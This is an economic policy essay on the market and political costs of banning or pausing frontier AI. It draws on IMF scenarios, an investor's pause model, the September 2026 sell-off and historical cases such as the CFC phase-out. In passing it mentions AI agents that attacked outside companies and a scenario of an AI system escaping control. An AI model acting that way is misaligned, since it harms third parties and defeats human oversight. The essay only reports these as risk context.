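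In October 2025, the IMF modeled a moderate fall in AI shares combined with tighter credit and found that it would reduce global growth by 0.4 percent relative to the baseline. The following January, it added that American shares looked only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com years, because today's technology companies earn much more. But the stock market is now much larger relative to the economy, so even a smaller correction could noticeably reduce consumption.

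The IMF's scenarios for October 2026 include a full crash, in which investors lose confidence, American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices collapse and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, and poor countries suffer as well as rich ones, 凤凰网 reports. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say how likely it was. The loss is about three times the earlier estimate, partly because the IMF assumed a worse crash.

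The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent this year (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). If growth in 2028 were otherwise similar, the crash would reduce it to about 1.8 percent. Many countries would go into recession, but the global slowdown would be less severe than in 2009, when the world economy stopped growing altogether.

Governments might also be less able to help if a crash came in 2027 or 2028. Vamvakidis and Wu write that high debt, inflation and borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room to support their economies than in the past. In the IMF's latest test of banks under severe stress, which wasn't specific to AI, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets fell below regulators' minimum capital requirements, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

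The Bank of England can point to one week of November 2026 as a small real-life test. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and hedge funds made the fall worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing. Other markets were mostly calm, and prices partly recovered. A one-third fall in AI shares would destroy roughly $10 trillion in market value. The Bank thinks that in a more severe shock, investors who lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds.

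In its crash scenario, the IMF notes that investors could also lose confidence if an AI system escaped control or someone used one for a destructive cyberattack. Pensions could therefore lose value even if superintelligence stays legal, which weakens the too-big-to-ban argument. Politicians comparing a ban with the status quo should count some risk of a crash under both.

### Would small shareholders vote against a ban?

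Tens of millions of Americans own AI shares, most of them in small amounts. Whether that makes them oppose a ban depends on whether owning shares changes people's politics. Comparing owners with non-owners can't answer this, because owners are also richer and older. Three studies avoided this problem.

Before the Israeli election of 2015, Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian shares and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports that these voters moved toward parties more supportive of the peace process. The shares were worth too little for self-interest to explain the change. Trading seems to have made people think about what conflict costs the whole economy.

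This is the most worrying result for supporters of a ban. If watching share prices makes people more aware of economic risk, opponents need only persuade investors that a ban would hurt the economy. But the same attention could help a ban after an AI disaster, once investors had seen what an uncontrolled system could do to the market, because the Israeli voters became more willing to support a policy that reduced a danger.

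In a similar experiment in England, Margalit and Shayo gave people money to invest in shares for six weeks (*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, 2021). Recipients moved to the right on fairness, personal responsibility and economic policy, apparently because they came to know markets better and distrust them less. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2016) examines Finnish customer-owned companies that gave their customers tradable shares. In the affected areas, the vote share of right-of-center parties rose by 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points. A shift of that size can decide a close election, though right-of-center voters don't necessarily oppose a ban on superintelligence.

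In all three studies people knew that they owned shares, and in the two experiments they chose which ones to buy or sell. People who save through a target-date fund don't have to do either. Workers who haven't looked at their account since they joined the company probably haven't learned much about markets from it, and few could say how much Nvidia stock they own. They are exposed to AI, but that may have little influence on how they vote until a crash brings it into the news.

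The state of the national economy may influence voters more than the size of their own accounts. Kinder and Kiewiet, in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), found that American voters responded more to how they thought the national economy was doing than to their own finances. A voter who owned no shares could therefore still punish a government for a crash. An $8,000 loss in a retirement account might also have little political effect if unemployment stayed low and the market began to recover.

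Resistance to a ban from people who own shares would probably come mostly from retirees and wealthy households. Retirees vote at higher rates than young people, have larger balances and less time to wait for a recovery, and many check their accounts because they withdraw money from them. Wealthy shareholders are fewer, but a household that loses $200,000 has a strong reason to call a member of Congress or donate to an opponent. The typical worker would probably join them only if the crash led to a recession.

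## What a ban would do to share prices and to existing AI business

Existing estimates of pension savers' losses assume that AI shares would fall by a third. It is hard to know how far they would fall under a ban, because no government has come close enough to passing one for investors to react. The nearest evidence comes from a private investor's model of a two-year pause, in which American shares fall 27.8 percent, and from one day in September 2026, when shares fell 0.48 percent after the heads of the largest AI laboratories called for slower progress. These figures are far apart but compatible, since the first is for an actual pause and the second followed only a call to slow down.

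### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 an individual investor published a model of how a pause would affect share prices, partly to protect their own savings and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose one. In the scenario, job losses and alarming accidents lead governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centers above a threshold roughly matching the best AI of 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI improves at a fifth of its former speed. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that allow half the progress an unregulated industry would make.

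The S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. Chipmakers and AI laboratories lose the most.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| AI laboratories | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
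| Other companies | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

The four AI sectors together are down 43 percent at first and 34 percent after a year, which is close to the one-third fall assumed for savers. The other companies recover almost completely. The investor attributes part of the initial drop to panic and margin calls, in which lenders demand money back from people who bought shares on credit. The total also includes the laboratories, some of which may not be in the index by 2028. Without them, the immediate fall would be 26 percent.

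Existing AI business barely shrinks in this scenario. AI revenue falls 2 percent, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, then rises to $1.22 trillion in 2029. Shares fall because investors were counting on revenue of $2.43 trillion in 2029 and $200 trillion in 2040. After a pause, revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion.

The immediate fall in the index depends on how central AI is to economic growth and how much of AI's near-term value requires new frontier training runs. It ranges from 18.9 percent if both are low to 35.9 percent if both are high. The investor kept the other assumptions at their middle values, so this range is not a margin of error.

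The length of the pause makes little difference to the loss, which is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. The rules that follow the pause have more effect. The loss is 24.5 percent if they allow three-quarters of the unregulated rate of progress, and 30.3 percent if they allow less than a third. The model is therefore hard to apply to a ban. A strict ban with no later resumption would probably cause a larger loss than any of these versions, but a ban that stopped only superintelligence might permit more progress than the investor's post-pause rules and so cause a smaller loss.

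### Problems with the model

The most doubtful assumption is that, without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. An economy growing that fast doubles in less than three years. The $200 trillion of AI revenue in 2040 is also more than the world economy now produces in a year.

The investor presents the 30 percent mainly as what markets would believe in 2028, which is a reasonable way to model share prices because they depend on beliefs. But if investors in 2028 expect growth closer to normal, less of the value of their shares will come from distant AI profits, and a pause will destroy less of it. None of the published variations changes the 30 percent assumption.

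The investor also assumes that share prices before the pause would be reasonable if no pause were coming. If they were a bubble, announcing a pause might burst it and cause a larger fall. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, but voters would probably blame the pause for all of it.

The model's summary gives the AI sector's loss in value as $839.51 trillion, which is clearly wrong, because the AI companies in it are worth only $37 trillion and the total loss for all companies is $20.02 trillion. The figure is almost exactly 7.5 times the summary's $111.93 trillion present value of lost AI revenue (what that future revenue would be worth today). The code probably multiplies the present value by a ratio of share value to annual revenue, which would count the same money several times, because the present value already adds up many years of revenue. The losses by sector add up correctly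 to $20.02 trillion, so the mistake doesn't seem to affect the 27.8 percent.

One reader objected that the model seemed to equate the stock market with the economy. The reader argued that investors who sell AI shares soon buy others, and new factories and projects follow more slowly, so the lasting harm would come from lost productivity. This is a good reason not to read a 27.8 percent fall in shares as a 27.8 percent loss of output. But shareholders would still lose money, because when a company's expected profits vanish, its shares lose value without any other company necessarily gaining the same amount.

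Another reader asked what a permanent or decades-long ban would cost, because two years wouldn't be enough to make superintelligence safe. The investor expected any real pause to be a messy compromise and hoped governments could prohibit dangerous advances while letting general-purpose AI improve somewhat. A commenter replied that this would be hard, because nobody really knows which advances are dangerous and more complicated rules are harder to get adopted.

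Another objection in the comments was that the returns investors want from the laboratories would require AI to replace human labor on an enormous scale, which would itself be politically explosive. If so, voters might restrict AI well before 2040 even without a pause in 2028. Some of the revenue that the model counts as lost would then not have come in anyway.

### The sell-off of September 14

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a more capable version of the OpenAI agents that had attacked outside companies could cause a catastrophe. He proposed placing external evaluators in every frontier laboratory, coordinating limits on progress among companies in democracies, and then seeking a global agreement. Anthropic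 committed only to the evaluators.

Sam Altman backed the call and said OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. This was much less than a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

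When American markets opened on Monday, shares in companies that sell chips fell, while shares in most of the companies that buy them rose (Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Nvidia was down more than 3 percent and an index of semiconductor companies almost 6 percent. Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, but Amazon was down about 1.6 percent.

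The S&P 500 closed 0.48 percent lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Its technology sector lost 1.67 percent, but communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79 percent. Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent and its competitor AMD closed down 4 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 6 percent.

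Choe (2026) noted in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Some that rose were software companies, such as Autodesk (up 7.8 percent) and Intuit (up 5.5 percent), whose shares had suffered because investors feared competition from AI. Slower AI progress would give such companies more time, so an index fund may recover some of its Nvidia losses from their shares.

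Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the hyperscalers might not suffer. They have to keep building data centers to meet demand while AI improves quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and keep earning money from the ones they have. Suppose a cloud company takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $120 billion of it on data centers, which leaves $30 billion. If it halves that spending, it keeps $90 billion, while its suppliers lose $60 billion in sales. Luria pointed to Amazon, whose cash flow surged when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

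His argument holds only while customers keep paying for the finished data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rent far more capacity than they could afford unless they grow rapidly. A short slowdown might leave those contracts intact, but a permanent ban could leave a hyperscaler with unwanted buildings and a tenant that couldn't pay. That outcome is closer to the 34 percent loss in the investor's model.

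Traders had good reasons to doubt that even a slowdown would happen. Luria said that no lab had announced a pause in training. Technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing. President Trump called the danger a hoax the same day.

An investment manager quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) wanted to see canceled orders or construction deals before taking the slowdown seriously. Another thought credible safety rules could even make long-term spending on data centers easier to justify. AI shares held steadier on Tuesday, according to WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026).

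Other news also moved prices on Monday. Fighting in the Middle East pushed Brent crude oil close to $110 a barrel in the morning, though it settled at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. All of this tends to lower share prices, so the calls for a slowdown may have caused only part of the 0.48 percent fall. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank, a Japanese investor in the company. Choe reported that SoftBank's shares fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo.

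### Why the small fall doesn't show that a pause would be cheap

Share prices reflect possible events, weighted by how likely investors think they are. If a pause would reduce share values by 27.8 percent, each percentage point added to its probability should reduce them by about 0.28 percent today. A fall of 0.48 percent therefore fits a rise of 1.7 points in the perceived probability of a pause, for example from 5 percent to 6.7 percent. If a pause would instead reduce share values by 18.9 or 35.9 percent, the ends of the investor's range, the rise would be 2.5 or 1.3 points, respectively.

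A rise of under two points in the perceived probability of a pause is quite believable after a weekend in which the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown and the president rejected the idea. But the same fall in the index would also fit a pause that would lower it by only 5 percent, if the perceived probability had risen by almost 10 points. It is impossible to tell from the index alone whether investors expect a large loss from an unlikely pause or a smaller loss from a more likely one. That requires a separate measure of the probability, such as the price of a bet on whether a pause will happen.

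The differences between companies are more informative, because no single change in the probability of a pause can explain them. Dividing Nvidia's 3.3 percent fall by the 56.2 percent that chipmakers lose in the investor's model implies that the probability rose by about 6 points. But three of the largest hyperscalers went up that morning, when a higher chance of a pause should have pulled them down too.

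Traders were probably thinking about a slowdown milder than a ban, in which companies buy fewer chips but keep selling AI services. The day's trading supports Luria's view that hyperscalers could gain at the expense of their suppliers in such a slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about a ban, which would also take away some of the future products hyperscalers are building for.

### How much computing power goes to training

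A law against training would affect AI laboratories and cloud companies differently. Customers pay laboratories for inference, through subscriptions or per-use charges, while laboratories spend money on training in the hope of future sales. A laboratory could therefore keep nearly all of its revenue when a pause began, and its expenses would drop.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. R&D had the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which reports both years. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

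Cloud companies earn revenue when AI laboratories train models on their computers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If R&D again accounts for half of that, stopping it completely would cost OpenAI's cloud providers about $25 billion a year. They would also have to find other customers for the capacity they are still building for OpenAI.

At the end of 2025, most of the world's AI chips were used for something other than frontier developers' R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of all AI computing power, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. If all five devoted the same share of their computing power to R&D as OpenAI did, their R&D used less than a quarter of the world total. That fraction may have grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster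 than the rest of the world.

Epoch AI found that the final training runs that produce finished models account for only a small share of R&D spending on computing, with the rest going to experiments and other research. A law that forbids only the largest final runs would therefore idle few chips directly. Laboratories might still cut back on experiments, because they would have less reason to test ideas for models they could not legally train.

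The consultancy Futurum (2026) finds the same move toward inference in a narrower market, the infrastructure behind AI platforms that companies rent as a service. Training fell from 73.9 percent of spending there in 2022 to 41.4 percent in its latest estimate, and inference is likely to reach 71.7 percent by 2030. This market is worth about $39 billion, while the five largest hyperscalers expect to invest $795 billion in 2026, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. If they do, a training pause would do less harm to existing business each year, because more of the chips could legally stay in use.

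### A narrow ban, a training pause and a chip limit

The investor modeled only a pause, so comparing a pause with other designs requires working out who would lose sales and whether computing power would become scarcer or more plentiful. The table assumes that other major countries adopt the same rules.

| Design | Orders for new chips | Cost of renting chips | Who loses most | Existing AI services |
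|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban on superintelligence | Fall somewhat | Little change | AI laboratories | Continue and keep improving up to the legal limit |
| Pause on frontier training | Fall sharply | Falls | Chipmakers and laboratories | Continue but improve slowly |
| Limit on new chips | Fall to the limit | Rises | Chipmakers and users of AI | Continue but become more expensive |

A narrow ban would cost the least if companies could keep training better models below the legal limit. It would still badly hurt the laboratories, because their investors are paying for AI above that limit. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's filing to sell shares describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. The British draft bill would make automating AI research a crime, so a ban like it could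 remove the main reason to own Anthropic shares even if Claude stayed on sale.

Anthropic could probably survive that. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. It would be smaller than its investors hoped, and it might have to renegotiate its contracts for future computing power.

A training pause would hurt chipmakers more. It would free laboratories' R&D chips for inference, so chip rental prices would fall and hyperscalers would have less reason to order new chips. Businesses that use AI would benefit from lower prices. The laboratories would save money on training, but competition could force them to pass much of the saving on to customers, because no company could gain an advantage by training a better model.

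If a limit on new chips stopped supply from growing while demand for inference kept rising, existing chips would become more valuable. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could gain from the limit while their customers paid more. That might make the limit easier to pass, because the richest companies affected would have a reason to accept it. Chipmakers would lose sales whatever the chips were for.

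The details could change this order. A narrow ban with a vague definition might frighten investors more than a pause with a clear threshold, because they wouldn't know which products the ban covered. MIRI's proposed treaty, which combines limits on training with prohibitions on AI research and better chips, would probably cost more than any of the three alone. If the United States acted by itself, foreign developers could take customers from American companies, which would add to the losses under every design.

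### What could soften the losses

Reusing training chips for inference would protect the owners of those chips more than the chipmakers. If frontier R&D takes up a quarter of the world's AI computing power, a pause would increase the amount available for everything else by a third. Total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If demand for inference grew as quickly, it would absorb the freed chips in less than four months, and orders could then resume. If demand grew only 40 percent a year, absorbing them would take about ten months. The glut would last much longer if customers had wanted AI mainly for the improvements they expected.

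A phase-in would help workers and owners of hardware more than shareholders. AI chips lose value so quickly that an owner with three years' notice could earn back much of what they paid. Builders could finish their current projects and look for other work. But share prices would fall on the day of the announcement.

Suppose a law will end a line of business from which a company expects $10 billion a year in profit, and investors discount future profits at 8 percent a year. The business would be worth $125 billion if it continued forever. The first three years of profit account for $26 billion of that, so delaying the law by three years saves shareholders about a fifth of the loss. The delay also gives laboratories three more years to build superintelligence. A government could reduce that danger by stopping the largest training runs immediately and phasing in only the rules for chips and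 data centers.

Governments could afford to pay for idle chips but not for lost share value. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At $31,000 each, the price Scher and colleagues give, that many H100s would cost $190 billion, and the half used for R&D would cost $95 billion. If the developers' capacity has since grown 2.6-fold, the R&D half would now cost about $250 billion. Governments have spent comparable amounts in past crises.

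In the investor's model, shareholders are still down $12.69 trillion after a year. No government could repay that, and if one did, most of the money would go to wealthy households. Compensation would do more good if it went to the lenders that financed data centers, because their losses could spread to other borrowers. It could also cover broken construction contracts and retraining for workers, which would cost far less than propping up share prices.

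Lower interest rates would help companies that have nothing to do with AI. The investor expects an interest rate of 11 percent in 2029 without AI regulation and 7 percent with a pause. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $35 today at 11 percent and $51 at 7 percent, which helps explain why these companies' shares recover almost completely within a year.

That cushion may be smaller than it looks. A fall from 11 percent to 7 percent would still leave rates above the 5 percent yield on ten-year government bonds in September 2026. If markets in 2028 don't expect explosive growth, rates won't be near 11 percent before a pause and will have less room to fall. High inflation, like that of autumn 2026, would also limit how far the Federal Reserve could cut its own rate.

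## What governments have done when a policy carried a large economic cost

If the too-big-to-ban argument is right, governments will back away from policies that cause losses on the scale of a ban. Of four cases that test this, only President Trump's new tariffs led to a retreat within days. He suspended most of them in April 2025, a week after announcing them, as markets fell. In spring 2020, governments around the world closed much of their economies to slow a pandemic. China began restricting borrowing by property developers the same year, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production of ozone-destroying CFCs.

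### The tariffs of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced a tariff of 10 percent on most imports, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. The S&P 500 fell about 12 percent over the next four trading days. On April 9, about 13 hours after the higher rates took effect, he suspended them for 90 days. He kept the 10 percent tariff and raised the new rate on Chinese imports from 84 to 125 percent, according to the Federal Register's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (2025).

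The Daily Upside reported that the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent that day. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) found an average gain of about 8.3 percent across the shares it examined. It attributes the gain to relief from only the most extreme tariffs, since much of the tariff risk remained.

In the order, Trump said he was suspending the tariffs because more than 75 trading partners had approached the United States to negotiate. Most outside accounts attribute the suspension to the bond market. Investors usually buy US government bonds in a panic, but this time they sold them, and the ten-year yield rose from about 4 to 4.5 percent in three trading days. The public held about $29 trillion of federal debt, so paying an extra half a percentage point of interest on it would eventually have cost the government about $145 billion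 a year.

While shares were plunging, Trump predicted that markets would boom, but on the day he suspended the tariffs, he conceded that the bond market was "getting a little queasy" (CBS News, *Why did Trump pause the tariffs?*). *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'* (Tully, 2025) argues that the fall in shares hadn't much bothered him. Stein (2025), a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, saw "little doubt" that worries about bonds drove the decision. The Federal Reserve found that bonds had become harder to trade but that "trading remained orderly" (Yung, 2025, *Treasury Market Trading Stayed Orderly In April*), so fear of a crisis seems to have been enough to prompt the suspension.

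This episode is the best recent evidence for the argument that AI is too big to ban. Before the retreat, shares fell by less than half of the 27.8 percent that the private investor's model predicts for a two-year AI pause.

If bonds were what mattered, though, a ban on superintelligence might not cause the same alarm. Tariffs raise import prices, and these tariffs gave foreigners a reason to sell American assets. A ban would reduce investment and borrowing, which should lower yields at first. Yields could still rise if insurers and hedge funds had to sell government bonds to cover losses on AI shares and loans.

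Trump could also end his tariffs with a signature. Congress would have to vote to repeal a ban, and a country leaving MIRI's proposed treaty would have to give a year's notice. These requirements would protect a ban from one bad week in the markets. They might also make politicians more reluctant to pass one, because they couldn't quickly undo it.

No visible danger prompted the tariffs. Trump had declared the trade deficit a national emergency, but the United States had run a deficit for decades, and few voters would notice another 90 days of it. Shareholders lost money first, and importers and their customers paid the tariffs that remained. The April announcement included no compensation, although the administration promised farmers $12 billion in December.

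The retreat was also less complete than it looked in April. Trump suspended most of the extra tariffs on China too in May (The White House's *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates to Reflect Discussions*) and extended the pause for other countries in July (The White House's *Extending the Modification of the Reciprocal Tariff Rates*), but new country rates took effect in August. By late 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale put the average effective tariff at about 17 percent, up from 2.5 percent at the start of the year.

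Investors had largely stopped worrying by then. American Banker's *Fed points to market froth as leading stability risk* reported that share prices were again near the top of their historical range relative to earnings, and that the extra interest companies paid to borrow, compared with the government, was no higher than before April. Market pressure had forced Trump to drop a policy he imposed suddenly, but investors then tolerated a large part of it when he introduced it in stages. They might also tolerate a phased ban, although AI shares would still fall as soon as investors expected it.

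### The closures of spring 2020

Most US governors had issued stay-at-home orders by early April 2020, even though the S&P 500 had fallen 34 percent between February 19 and March 23, a larger drop than in the investor's model of an AI pause. US employers cut some 22 million jobs in March and April. In the second quarter, American output fell about 8 percent and British output fell by about a fifth.

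The danger of Covid-19 was easy to see. When California's governor ordered people to stay home on March 19, 2020, the United States had recorded only about 200 deaths from the virus, but Americans had watched hospitals in northern Italy run out of beds. In a Pew Research Center survey that April, about two-thirds of Americans were more worried that states would lift the restrictions too quickly than too slowly.

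Governments also replaced much of the lost income. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's GDP. It sent most adults $1,200, gave small businesses loans that many never had to repay, and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. A worker who had earned $600 a week and qualified for $270 from the state now received $870. Ganong, Noel and Vavra, in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), calculated that 76 percent of eligible workers could collect more in benefits than they had lost in wages. Americans' total disposable income rose in 2020, even after inflation. Britain paid 80 percent of the wages of furloughed workers, up to £2,500 a month, at a cost of about £70 billion.

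Voters did not always punish the governments responsible. New Zealand had one of the strictest closures in the world, and its output fell by about a tenth in a single quarter. In October 2020, Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won half the vote and the first outright majority since the country adopted proportional representation. Trump lost the US election a few weeks later, but his handling of the virus was as much an issue as the economy.

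The pandemic closures are weaker evidence that governments will accept large losses than their size suggests, because much of the damage would have happened without them. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location data to compare neighboring places under different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. Most people stayed home because they were afraid of the virus. Nobody is currently canceling data centers out of fear of superintelligence, so a ban would cause nearly all of the losses that followed it.

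People also expected the closures to end. Shares were back at a record by August 2020, whereas a permanent ban would remove some expected profits for good. Borrowing was also cheap in 2020. The ten-year yield was below 1 percent for most of the year, so $2.2 trillion of new debt cost less than $22 billion a year in interest. The same debt would cost $110 billion a year at 5 percent, which the yield briefly reached in September 2026.

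### China's limits on property developers

In August 2020, Chinese regulators summoned a dozen large property developers and gave them three limits, soon called the "three red lines". Liabilities had to stay below 70 percent of assets, not counting money that buyers had paid in advance. Net debt could not exceed the owners' equity, and cash had to cover short-term debt. A developer that broke all three could not add to its debt. Other developers could increase their debt by 5 percent a year for each limit they met, up to 15 percent for meeting all three.

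*Peak China Housing* (Rogoff and Yang, 2020) estimated that real estate and the industries that supply it accounted for 29 percent of Chinese GDP. US spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of American GDP. The Chinese figure is much broader, since it includes inputs such as the steel in the buildings, but no reasonable adjustment closes the gap.

The government was worried about a debt crisis. Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, called property the country's biggest "gray rhino", meaning a large, obvious threat that people ignore. Most home buyers, who had seen prices rise for most of two decades, couldn't see the danger.

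Evergrande, a developer with about $300 billion in liabilities, defaulted in December 2021. Official statistics show that the floor area of new homes and other buildings sold fell 46 percent, from 1.79 billion square meters in 2021 to 0.97 billion in 2024. Developers started about two-thirds less construction in 2024 than in 2020. Local governments rely heavily on selling land, and their income from it fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024.

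Households bore much of the loss. Housing made up about 59 percent of urban families' assets in a 2019 survey by China's central bank. Many buyers had also paid for apartments that developers could no longer afford to finish. In summer 2022, buyers in dozens of cities stopped paying their mortgages in protest. The government had offered them no compensation in advance, but after the protests it arranged special loans to complete the buildings.

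A broader retreat began in November 2022, when regulators told banks to extend developers' loans. In May 2024 the central bank offered 300 billion yuan in cheap funding to buy unsold homes and cut the minimum down payment for first-time buyers to 15 percent, but sales kept falling. The economy still grew, by about 3 percent in 2022 and 5 percent in each of the next two years on official figures, which some economists think are too high. Manufacturing and exports made up for part of the lost construction.

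China's government restricted a sector that made up a far larger share of its economy than AI does of America's, and kept the restriction for more than two years. It is less clear whether the government knowingly accepted the eventual cost, because the rules were meant to slow borrowing and regulators may not have expected the slump to be so deep or so hard to reverse. Chinese leaders also face no competitive elections, so the case offers little guidance on what Congress would do.

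China's property slowdown is more useful for judging whether the country could join a treaty. It showed that Beijing can restrain a favored industry despite the expense. But with property still weak, Beijing has more reason to want growth from technology, and it could be wary of starting another slowdown after losing control of this one.

### The phase-out of CFCs

CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled aerosol sprays, and cleaned circuit boards. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In response, a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, estimated that businesses directly connected to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The United States still banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after consumers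 had begun to avoid them.

Further regulation stalled until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists still disagreed about its cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Maxwell and Briscoe think the image of a hole frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline could not have. The treaty required members to halve CFC use by 1998, and the US Senate approved it unanimously.

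EPA estimated that the benefits of controlling ozone-depleting chemicals would far exceed the costs. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) projected that without controls, ozone loss would cause about 3.7 million additional skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2075. The agency put a dollar value on the lives saved, as Jones did for AI. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* reports total US benefits of $3,575 billion and costs of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. The benefits would have been $1,373 billion even if no other country had joined, whereas a country that banned superintelligence alone could not expect benefits on a similar scale.

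Critics of the CFC phase-out expected it to cost more. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994) estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The upper figure is about $10 billion a year, or 0.14 percent of US GDP at the time. The estimate included energy costs, but the new equipment was more efficient and was saving its owners $480 million a year by 2000, according to *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*.

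DuPont's change of position in 1986 made the treaty much easier to adopt. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the aerosol ban had left producers with too many factories. DuPont had identified possible substitutes and expected to sell them for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs to create a market for the substitutes.

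However, governments had committed to the cuts before safe replacements were ready, without knowing whether every substitute would work. In March 1988, DuPont officials thought alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

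Customers paid most of the cost of phasing out CFCs, but in amounts too small to notice. If a $700 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18. Producers got no compensation, and Congress taxed their windfall from selling the last CFCs at higher prices. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with $240 million.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and they also planned to ban imports from them of products containing CFCs (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*). A superintelligence treaty could similarly deny chips to countries that didn't join.

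The phase-out then went faster than planned. Reported sales of CFC-12, the main refrigerant, fell from about 425,000 metric tons in 1987 to 83,000 in 1995, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002).

### How much bigger is the AI industry?

Scher's figure of $4 trillion for Nvidia is 400 times his figure of $10 billion for the CFC market, but the first is the value of a whole company and the second appears to be a year of sales. By that method, a bakery that sells $1 million of bread a year would look a third the size of an identical bakery that had just been bought for $3 million.

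The gap is much smaller when both figures are sales. The Los Angeles Times put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988, without specifying whether that covered the United States or the world. Nvidia's sales were about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026.

| Measure | CFCs | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales, Nvidia for AI | $2.7 billion | $216 billion | 80 |
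| The same, after inflation | $7.4 billion | $216 billion | 29 |
| The same, as a share of US GDP | 0.05% | 0.7% | 14 |
| Wider activity, as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4 |

The second row matches Scher's rough guess of thirty times. The third row is more relevant to the political question, because the American economy has also grown since 1988.

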